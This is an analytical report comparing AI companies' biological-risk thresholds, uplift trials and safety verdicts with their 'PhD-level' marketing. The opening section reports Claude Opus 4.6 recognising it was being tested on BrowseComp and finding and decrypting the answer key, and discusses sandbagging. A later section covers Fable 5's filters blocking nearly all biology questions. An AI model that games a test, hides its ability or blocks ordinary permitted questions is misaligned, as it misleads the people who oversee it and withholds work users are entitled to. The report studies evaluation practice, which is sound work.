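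### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation can also fail when the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or deliberately do badly (sandbagging). In either case, more attempts and better tools wouldn't necessarily reveal its full ability. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

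Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, an unofficial summary of a post by Anthropic, describes two runs on problems from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. In both, Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, and found and decrypted the answer key. The test has 1,266 problems, so the effect on the overall score was tiny.

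One of Opus 4.6's uplift results might look like sandbagging, as if the model recognised the trial and held back. Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a full protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, which is oddly lower than the 0.61 scored by those who used the older Opus 4.5.

Anthropic offers a simpler possible explanation, which is that participants had different amounts of time:

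| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results on both measures improve with every extra day. Three trials can't prove that time was the cause, but we don't need to assume that the model held back. Opus 4.6 also scored about the same as Opus 4.5 on virology questions with images and better on questions about creative biology, which would be strange if it were hiding its general knowledge of biology.

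The suspicion seems to draw on doubts about other tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues for being very sceptical when a model fails a test that it has an incentive to fail. The argument is about a test of whether the model could choose the best moments to take harmful actions, not about the virology trial. The commentary also considers sandbagging an unlikely reason for Opus 4.6's lower score on another test of covert behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a real source of error, but there is very little evidence that it affected this uplift result.

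### How much of the gap can elicitation explain?

In cybersecurity, elicitation probably explains part of the gap, but not most of it for the models of 2025. AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, both released in autumn 2025, on The Last Ones with the same limit of 100 million tokens as Mythos Preview. Neither finished the attack, which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. More thorough testing would probably have raised the scores of models like these, but it seems unlikely to have shown them reliably carrying out whole attacks. GPT-5 is older than both, so OpenAI would probably still have rated it below High in cybersecurity even if it had tested the model with more tokens.

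The explanation has become more important since then because newer models make better use of large token budgets. With a small budget, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview would both have failed the range, hiding the large difference between them. A reassuring cyber result for a 2026 model therefore means little unless the developer also says how many tokens the model could use.

Elicitation explains less in biology. GPT-5 and Grok 4 already beat experts on written virology tests, so the reassuring parts of their safety reports didn't rest on low scores there. Google's doubts about how much Gemini 3 Pro could help came partly from experts who tried to get more out of the model than the internet offered. Better prompts or longer reasoning might have supplied some of the detail they found missing, but neither would give a novice hands-on lab skills.

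McFadyen and colleagues tested no biological threat tasks, so it is still uncertain how much a bigger budget would help with those. Tests seem most likely to miss a model's ability on long design tasks that it can do entirely on a computer. SecureBio gave GPT-5 one such task in virology and found that performance varied strongly with how the model was configured.

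## How much help, and to whom, counts as dangerous?

A model can beat experts on questions about biological weapons and still fall below a company's danger threshold. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of 33 such questions, which scientists with PhDs in the relevant fields had also answered. Opus 4 outperformed the experts on 17. Anthropic called this "well below the threshold of concern", because it had set the threshold at 27.

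Anthropic warned that human grading made these scores unreliable, but the exact scores matter less here than how high the threshold is. A model could match PhDs on half the questions and still fall far short of it. A threshold that high is defensible, because a novice who knows nothing about the subject needs the model to be right about nearly everything.

In 2025, safety reports included measurements of help that companies considered too small to count, and verdicts changed when a company redefined its threshold. We would expect both if high thresholds explain the gap between advertising and safety reports.

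### Four definitions of dangerous help

The table compares the companies' 2025 biology thresholds. The wording comes from OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's system card for Opus 4. The xAI entry uses a passage from the company's policy that appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

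| Company and threshold | Whose ability | Compared with what | Known or novel threats | What harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice | Tools available in 2021 | Known | Severe biological harm |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Google's own "reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
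| Anthropic, ASL-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Tools available in 2023 | Not specified, but novel design is an example under the higher ASL-4 | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it, with a focus on pandemics |
| xAI, general concern | "Bad actors" | Not specified | Not specified | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

OpenAI and Anthropic define the person being helped by skill, while Google DeepMind defines them by resources. A trained virologist with little money might therefore count under Google's definition but not under OpenAI's. The concern in xAI's entry is lower barriers to weapons in general.

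The choice of baseline matters more with every release. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them crossing the threshold. Google DeepMind avoids this by comparing access to its models with having no generative AI, and OpenAI's 2021 baseline has a similar effect because it predates ChatGPT. Anthropic's 2023 baseline sets a slightly higher bar for uplift, since the tools of 2023 already included early chatbots.

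However, once a model has reached the threshold, Google DeepMind may still consider what other public models offer when deciding whether to release it. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, the added risk is probably low. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

Help with novel weapons usually falls under a separate, higher threshold. Anthropic's 2026 version is CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not reach it.

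### Who gains the most?

An expert AI assistant can fall short of a threshold for dangerous help with both trained scientists and novices. It mainly saves time for scientists, who already have most of the skill, while novices lack the skill to use its good advice or notice its bad advice. Google's outside testers found roughly this pattern with Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI got a similar but more worrying result when it tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They rated it about as good as a specialist on tasks that needed only knowledge. They thought it might compress days of research into minutes and could significantly help users, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement.

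The experts were less worried about beginners, who would still need practical skills and critical judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost them thousands of dollars. But the experts also told OpenAI that the real threat is a resourceful, persistent novice.

OpenAI's threshold is about novices, so a large benefit to graduate students wouldn't by itself put a model over it. Anthropic has one threshold for people with a basic technical background and another for state weapons programmes. Graduate students with laboratory experience are in neither group, though these experts expected them to gain the most.

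*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to novices is probably the wrong thing to measure when the worry is human extinction, because help to experts matters more and comes first. The invented numbers from earlier in this report show why that could be right. If a model raises a trained scientist's chance of success from 40% to 60%, each of the scientist's attempts adds 0.2 expected successes. If it raises a novice's chance from 0.1% to 0.5%, it takes 50 novice attempts to add as much.

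But there are far more novices than virologists, so novices could still account for most of the added risk. That depends on how many people in each group would ever try, which no test of a model can measure.

Saving time can also be harmful, because someone who finishes the planning in a week instead of a month can start again sooner after a failure. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time, but judged the savings too small to lead to additional expected harm at a severe scale. That judgement may well be correct.

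### Google moves its threshold

Google is the best test of the threshold explanation because it changed its definition between two models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold, but later concluded that it hadn't. Google published version 3 of its framework on 22 September, and in November it reported that the newer Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached even the alert threshold.

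Weaker knowledge of biology probably doesn't explain this, since Gemini 3 Pro's scores on written biology tests had held steady or improved.

Google explains that the new framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Its earlier assessments focused mainly on what a model could do in isolation, while the new ones more directly estimate how much additional harm to expect once people use the model. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post announcing the change, says Google "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest oversight.

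In simplified form, the quantity Google now cares about is:

- additional expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm from each success

A model with excellent scientific knowledge could score close to zero on this measure if attackers can find the same information online or would fail at the laboratory work anyway, so it is sensible to look beyond exam results. But each of the three terms is difficult to estimate, so Google has moved from something it could measure fairly well to something more important that it largely has to guess. It acknowledges that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

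The two verdicts are no longer comparable, because Google judged Deep Think under the old version of its framework and Gemini 3 Pro under the new one. Both the model and the threshold changed. To separate the two effects, Google would have to report how each model does under both versions. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro gives only the old verdict on Deep Think and the new verdict on Gemini 3 Pro.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI make a broader version of this complaint. They assessed the safety policies of 12 companies, two of which, Google DeepMind and xAI, revised their policies during the study. They argue that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitments. They add that this may matter most when a revision comes close to an important release. Google's revision came two months before the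 release of Gemini 3 Pro.

They also found that all 12 companies poorly defined how much risk they would accept, often using words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Google's threshold has this problem, so two careful people could agree on everything Gemini 3 Pro can do and still disagree about whether the resulting harm would be "severe".

Google published a general reason for its September 2025 revision, but the framework's section on past changes contained only the dates of earlier versions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an update published in April, itemises the changes made in that version but still gives only a date for the September 2025 revision.

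There is also evidence that Google was not simply trying to make its models look safer. Gemini 3 Pro still met the alert threshold for cyberattacks under the new rules, and Google kept its biological safeguards as a precaution. The April update added a lower level for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm, so a model that falls short of the main threshold can still require a risk assessment.

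The same update gives Google more freedom to change its alert thresholds. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the capability threshold, the company may update the alert threshold. This could prevent false alarms, but a later, more capable model might then not set off the same warning.

The new definition was probably at least part of the reason for the better verdict, as Google's own wording suggests. The published evidence doesn't support the conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than Deep Think, though someone who compared only the two verdicts might draw it.

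### Anthropic puts a number on dangerous help

Anthropic's threshold is easier to check because the company tied it to a trial with people. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. (OpenAI's earlier trial with GPT-4 isn't in the list, perhaps because it involved an older model.)

Participants in the trial had up to two days to write a detailed plan for how a hypothetical attacker could acquire a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had a Claude model with extended reasoning and research tools but without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on how well they dealt with the key steps.

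| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were both below 2.8. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 threshold, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 did, because Opus 4 was too close.

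Sonnet 4 gave measurable help that didn't count as dangerous. People who used it scored 17 percentage points higher than people with only the internet, and Anthropic released it without the stricter safeguards. The evidence was somewhat weaker because participants used an early version that was probably less capable than the final one.

Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) instead emphasised that plans written with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, had substantially fewer critical failures than plans written with only the internet.

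As Ho and Berg noticed, no model could reach the fivefold threshold if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but its meaning is unclear. If it means an increase of 80 percentage points, the required score would be 105%, which is also impossible. If it means a score of 80% with the model's help, a good enough model could reach it.

The lower limit can fail more dangerously, because a strong internet-only group could make it impossible for the trial to detect a dangerous model. If the internet-only group had scored 40%, even a model that led every participant to a perfect plan would have a ratio of only 2.5, which Anthropic's rule treats as acceptable. The same would happen at any internet-only score above about 36%.

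The limits make more sense for the real-world chance of a successful attack, which is presumably small enough to increase fivefold. They seem to come from Anthropic's analysis of that risk. The company applied similar limits to written plans and called this conservative, because a plan leaves out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. An improvement on paper would probably shrink in practice. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the results, but scores for written plans still have a maximum, which can make a fivefold increase impossible.

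### When a small increase matters

Any rule based on ratios can also fail to flag a harmful increase. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 7%. (These numbers are invented and unrelated to the similar percentages in the physical laboratory trial, where the group with models did slightly worse.) The ratio is 1.4, far below a fivefold threshold and well within Anthropic's acceptable range.

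Now suppose there are 50 independent attempts:

- without the model: 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 expected successes
- with the model: 50 × 0.07 = 3.5 expected successes

The model has caused one additional success on average. If a success means a pandemic, almost nobody would call that an acceptable increase.

The result depends heavily on the starting chance. If the chance rose from 0.05% to 0.07% instead, the ratio would still be 1.4, but 50 attempts would add only 0.01 expected successes. If it rose from 0.01% to 0.05%, the model would meet the fivefold threshold but add only 0.02 expected successes. A company that reports only the ratio leaves out the starting chance, which people need to judge the danger.

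Fifty serious attempts may be many more than will ever happen. Google's newer definition requires the company to estimate both the number of attempts and the harm from each success. Leaving them out makes Anthropic's ratio easier to calculate, but it is also the ratio's main weakness.

### From "no evidence" to "cannot rule it out"

The same result can seem reassuring or worrying depending on what the company has to prove. Suppose that the ±13 points in Anthropic's trial describe the spread among participants and that each group had nine people. The true ratio for Opus 4 could then plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6. With that range, Anthropic could not have proved that the model was dangerous, because the whole range is below 5, or that the risk was acceptable, because part of the range is above 2.8.

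Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Most of its tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder and usually require trials with people. For two long virology tasks, it set a rule-out limit of 50% and a rule-in limit of 80%. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both between the two limits.

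A score between the limits required further evaluation, so the final decision depended on judgement across many tests. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Opus 4 in May 2025.

Doubts about how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds people back made it harder to rule out the danger. In 2024, Anthropic had run a laboratory pilot with only eight people and found no evidence that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, including those with only the internet. The company thought this might mean that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than many people had suggested. If the company has to show that a model is safe, it can't rely on that barrier while its strength is uncertain.

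OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July, treating it as High despite having no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, and it remained below the median PhD scientist at correcting laboratory protocols. But it improved at finding and combining information from many sources. It correctly answered four of ten difficult biology questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

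OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold. Improvements that might each look minor could together move a model past it. Three weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary classification.

These decisions changed what a safety report had to show. As Stein-Perlman observed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a company can argue either that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that the model is safe despite having them. Until May 2025, companies relied on the first argument. By late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and were relying on safeguards to prevent misuse.

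A company that takes this second approach can call its model PhD-level without contradicting its safety report, because it no longer has to claim that the model would give an attacker little help. But then its filters must stop people from getting dangerous help through its service, and its security must stop them from stealing the model and running it without filters.

Stein-Perlman thought the evidence for this was uneven. In his view, OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not a complete case for safety, while Google DeepMind had published almost no details. He doubted xAI's claims about refusals because Grok 4 still answered direct requests about making a known chemical weapon, although he allowed that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

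Stein-Perlman was more worried about theft. He thought it very implausible that xAI could keep its model safe from motivated non-state attackers, as the company claimed. He believed Google DeepMind's more modest security claim but thought that level of protection was inadequate. In April 2026, Google raised the security level it recommends for models that reach its biology threshold, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

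Google had partly returned to the older argument by then. Stein-Perlman had included Deep Think among the models that might have dangerous abilities. In November 2025, Google judged Gemini 3 Pro acceptable to release because it hadn't reached any capability threshold. That judgment therefore depended on the definition Google had adopted in September.

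## Does the same gap appear at the higher bar for novel weapons?

By 2026, Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep its strongest models from helping someone make a known biological weapon. In its safety reports, the company still reached a reassuring conclusion about the models' abilities, but for the harder task of creating a new kind of weapon. Over the same period, its announcements shifted from exam scores to scientific discoveries.

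Anthropic has a separate threshold for each kind of weapon, with "CB" standing for chemical and biological. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, gives these definitions, slightly simplified here:

- **CB-1 (known weapons):** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to get and use a potentially catastrophic weapon.
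- **CB-2 (novel weapons):** the model can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. With it, a well-resourced team could do everything from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

A model can therefore greatly help a weapons programme yet fall short of the CB-2 threshold if the programme would still need its top scientist.

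Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to partners that Anthropic has vetted.

### The June 2026 verdict

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though the company found it hard to be fully confident either way. The model scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about two and a half times the specialists' average.

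Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It also thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

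That is very far from "no meaningful uplift". Anthropic also told customers about the danger, writing in the launch post that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". Google's earlier announcement of Gemini 3 contained nothing comparable.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be over the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, three plant-disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that plans like these would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

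Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if specialist knowledge made no difference and the six teams finished in random order, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it. The 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, not a measurement.

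Other tests had similar results. On a task that involved predicting how RNA sequences would perform in an experiment, Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Several experts who tested the model for dangerous abilities said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

Anthropic decided that the model did not meet the CB-2 threshold, mainly because of two weaknesses. The model was good at combining and extending published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, sometimes carrying out a plan after identifying a flaw in it, and it failed to account for how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to develop catastrophic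 scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

These weaknesses matter because a team would hire a world-leading specialist to make up for them. A novice's poor hands-on skills can't explain them, because the model itself fell short on the thinking part of the work.

Anthropic gave two broader reasons for caution about the impressive results. AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best science out of them takes expertise in both the subject and the models. The second reason is less reassuring for CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams that could presumably hire people with both kinds of expertise.

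Anthropic also couldn't test whether the model's biological designs would work in the laboratory. The verdict is therefore uncertain, since reviewers may have overrated some designs and underrated others.

### The verdicts up to November

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5 in July and about Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a repeat of the rice exercise, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With so few teams, the change from June probably means little.

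Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A score of 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's, and no expert had yet given any model that score. Two chemists rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

The testers also found two new weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, a mistake that only someone who knows the field is likely to catch. It also wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits the user had given, such as available space and staff.

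The experts tested an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. It saw similar problems in the final model and kept its verdict, but with modestly less confidence. The testing that counted most against CB-2 may therefore have slightly understated the final model's capabilities.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. According to thezvi's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which quotes the system card, the new exercises included one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

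Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. That model was evidently below CB-2 as well, since thezvi writes that Anthropic's results were still too low to trigger the threshold in November.

In June and September, experts judged the scenarios they had developed with the model to be largely feasible. The low feasibility scores that came later are better evidence, because the earlier experts were rating their own work. But the scales and tasks differ, so the later scores don't show a decline.

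thezvi agreed with the November verdict but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have changed it. Anthropic does set marks for "notable" performance on individual tests, but Mythos 5 passed several of those and stayed below the threshold. In the 2025 trial with Opus 4, Anthropic at least had a stated ratio, however flawed. For CB-2, the decision depends on how experts weigh many different results. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also points to Anthropic's dependence on exercises with people, and notes that the newest automated CB-2 test its writers knew of dated from May.

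### Can a model that makes discoveries design a weapon?

In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude and other language models couldn't yet do science autonomously at an expert level. A year later, Reuters reported that Anthropic had announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

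"Helped discover" can still be accurate if the group's account is right. But people who have worked on a problem for four years have decided that it is worth pursuing and thrown out many of the bad ideas. A model that then makes the last step has shown real scientific skill, but it hasn't shown that it could have replaced those people.

In November, Anthropic claimed that its model could work more independently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Anthropic says the model largely completed one of them on its own, a calculation about black holes that physicists had begun in 2003 and found too laborious to finish.

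This is impressive if it holds up, but it is also the sort of discovery one would expect from a model with great stamina and few original ideas. Physicists had already posed the problem, and solving it didn't require a laboratory. A new biological agent would have to work in living things, where arguments that seem plausible on paper often turn out to be wrong.

Protein design is closer to the worrying case. Chan and colleagues report that Claude has autonomously designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory experiments confirmed the designs. But they treat designing a working protein, building a viable organism and giving an organism hazardous properties as separate achievements. As of their 2026 review, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments confirming that it worked. This is only mildly reassuring,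 because hardly any responsible scientist would try such an experiment, let alone publish it.

Discoveries are also successes selected from a larger number of attempts. Suppose only 5% of a model's ideas work, and a laboratory can test 20 of them independently. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the laboratory could well have a discovery to announce even though most of the model's ideas are wrong. A world-leading specialist is valuable partly because they can tell which ideas to try.

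However, a state weapons programme with good laboratories could also test 20 ideas. Like the Copenhagen group, it would have experts who could ask the right questions and catch the model's mistakes. Discovery with expert collaborators therefore suggests that the model would be useful to experts with bad intentions, though it doesn't imply the end-to-end ability that CB-2 describes. Chan and colleagues think even a modest improvement could matter for such experts. That fits Anthropic's June finding, so its discovery claims and its safety verdict are mostly compatible.

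### Replacing an expert or enabling one

The very high threshold best explains the remaining gap. Anthropic's verdict depends on the difference between helping a top specialist and replacing one. If CB-2 covered models that significantly help well-resourced teams develop new weapons, Mythos 5 would seem to qualify, based on Anthropic's own finding.

OpenAI defines this threshold differently. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help.

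The first of these conditions assumes an expert is already involved, so a model like Mythos 5 might come closer to OpenAI's highest threshold than to Anthropic's. That depends on whether "enable" means making something possible or only making it easier. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating was for cybersecurity, which OpenAI judges separately, so it doesn't settle the question. Strong results in science or mathematics wouldn't be enough to meet the biology definition either, because an expert might still be unable to turn the model's answers into a working threat.

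A common scale would help. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a minimum threshold for biological risk that would apply to every company, but they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update among the changes to its safety policy since the previous risk report in February. The definitions in the June and September system cards are nearly identical, so the change doesn't complicate the comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, though it could complicate comparisons with earlier models.

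The difference in tasks also explains some of the gap, since a model can finish a hard calculation and still be poor at choosing what to work on. Exaggerated advertising explains less of it. The enzyme announcement may have given Claude more credit than the Copenhagen group thought it deserved, but Anthropic's testers also found the model extremely useful for research.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with new filters that block advanced biology research, even though it had judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2. This is further evidence that Anthropic thinks a model can be dangerous below that threshold.

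### The cost to biologists

When a filter blocks a biology question to Fable 5, an older Claude model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic reported that the two models' scores were similar wherever the filters were triggered. The company advertised state-of-the-art results in life-sciences research, but a biologist who paid for the public version mostly got the older model's answers to biology questions.

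The filters also blocked much more than weapons research. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. An anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the filters stopped people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework.

The biologist also objected to the reasoning behind the filters, arguing that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, so intelligence alone can't produce a sudden leap to a miracle drug or a new weapon. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's danger tests to see whether they measure anything real. The biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems that Anthropic lets outsiders see, and reported several apparent errors, including a question about a "human organ" whose data came from mouse genes.

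The point about experiments is good and supports Anthropic's view that the model can't yet replace a whole research programme. It is less persuasive as a reason to drop the filters, since a team with a laboratory can run the experiments. The complaint about BioMysteryBench is weaker than it looks, because the biologist admits to checking the questions only briefly and Anthropic uses the test to measure general scientific ability, not danger. If the errors are real, they cast more doubt on the advertising than on the safety verdict, and wrong answers in the key would normally lower a good model's score.

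Anthropic replied in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had blocked almost all biology questions on purpose. It argued that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so filters have trouble separating the two. Blocking nearly everything let it release the model for other uses in the meantime. It had also admitted in the June system card that it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

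Some evidence that the worry isn't hypothetical came in September. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were involved. Leong's headline makes a stronger claim than the article's summary, which describes "potentially dangerous biological research". Research that could support a weapon may also have a peaceful purpose, which is the ambiguity Anthropic had described.

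Anthropic has since loosened the filters. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions passed to an older model by about 85% and let through many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Help Net Security reports a further drop of about 40% with Fable 5.2 in November. If the two cuts compound, the filters now divert roughly 90% fewer biology questions than they did originally.

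Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so its restrictions now mainly hinder working scientists. They can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme or make do with Opus 5.

The filters can't stop everyone, though. In June, Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not think such states were prioritizing this.

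## Do commercial incentives or weak evidence explain the gap?

A company's "PhD-level" marketing and its report of limited dangerous uplift can both be true if they rest on different tasks, tests or thresholds, but only if the company had good evidence for the safety finding. A less charitable reader might suspect that the tests were too weak to support that finding, or that the company told customers and regulators whatever suited it.

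### Two questions for a reassuring test

Luca Righetti, a researcher who studies how AI companies test for biological risk, examined OpenAI's evidence on o1-preview in 2024. OpenAI had concluded that the model couldn't replace the laboratory skills that beginners lack, and it cited three multiple-choice tests as indirect evidence. Righetti asked two questions about each test:

- Is it clearly easier than helping a novice with the real task?
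- Does the model clearly fail it?

A test can rule out danger only if the model fails it and the dangerous task requires the ability being tested. Someone who can't boil an egg can't run a restaurant kitchen, but being able to boil an egg doesn't show that someone can run one. Failing a very hard test isn't very reassuring either, because a person can fail an exam for head chefs and still cook a good dinner.

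Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any testing, that a model could give a novice dangerous help:

| Test | A dangerous model passes | A harmless model passes | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 12% | 56% |

More than half of the original worry remains after a model fails the hard test, whereas failing the easy one nearly rules out the danger. A company that wants to show its model is safe should therefore look for easy tests that the model fails.

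OpenAI tested o1-preview on ProtocolQA, in which a model has to find what is wrong with a written laboratory protocol. That is probably easier than coaching a beginner through the work, especially when the answers are multiple choice, so a clear failure would have been good evidence that the model couldn't coach one. But o1-preview didn't clearly fail. Its final version scored 81%, while human experts with internet access had scored about 79% when the test's creators tried it on them. OpenAI didn't mention the experts' score.

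A near-final version of o1-preview scored 69.1% on the second test, which covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI again gave no human score, but it later reported a score of 63% for a strong PhD expert on what appear to be the same questions.

Only the third test, on planning molecular cloning, showed a clear gap. o1-preview scored 39.4%, compared with 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. The experts had specialist software and typically took between 10 minutes and an hour per question. But the test was designed to measure whether a model could help professional biologists with new research, so its questions may be harder than the cloning an attacker would need, and some weapons don't require any cloning.

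OpenAI's three tests therefore didn't support its conclusion about novices, though the conclusion may still have been correct. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices seemed to get at most modest help from newer models, so o1-preview probably wouldn't have helped them much either.

By the time OpenAI released o1's system card in December 2024, it had switched to the written version of the protocol test, on which every model scored below the median scientist. That is much better evidence, but a model can score below a scientist with a PhD without clearly failing.

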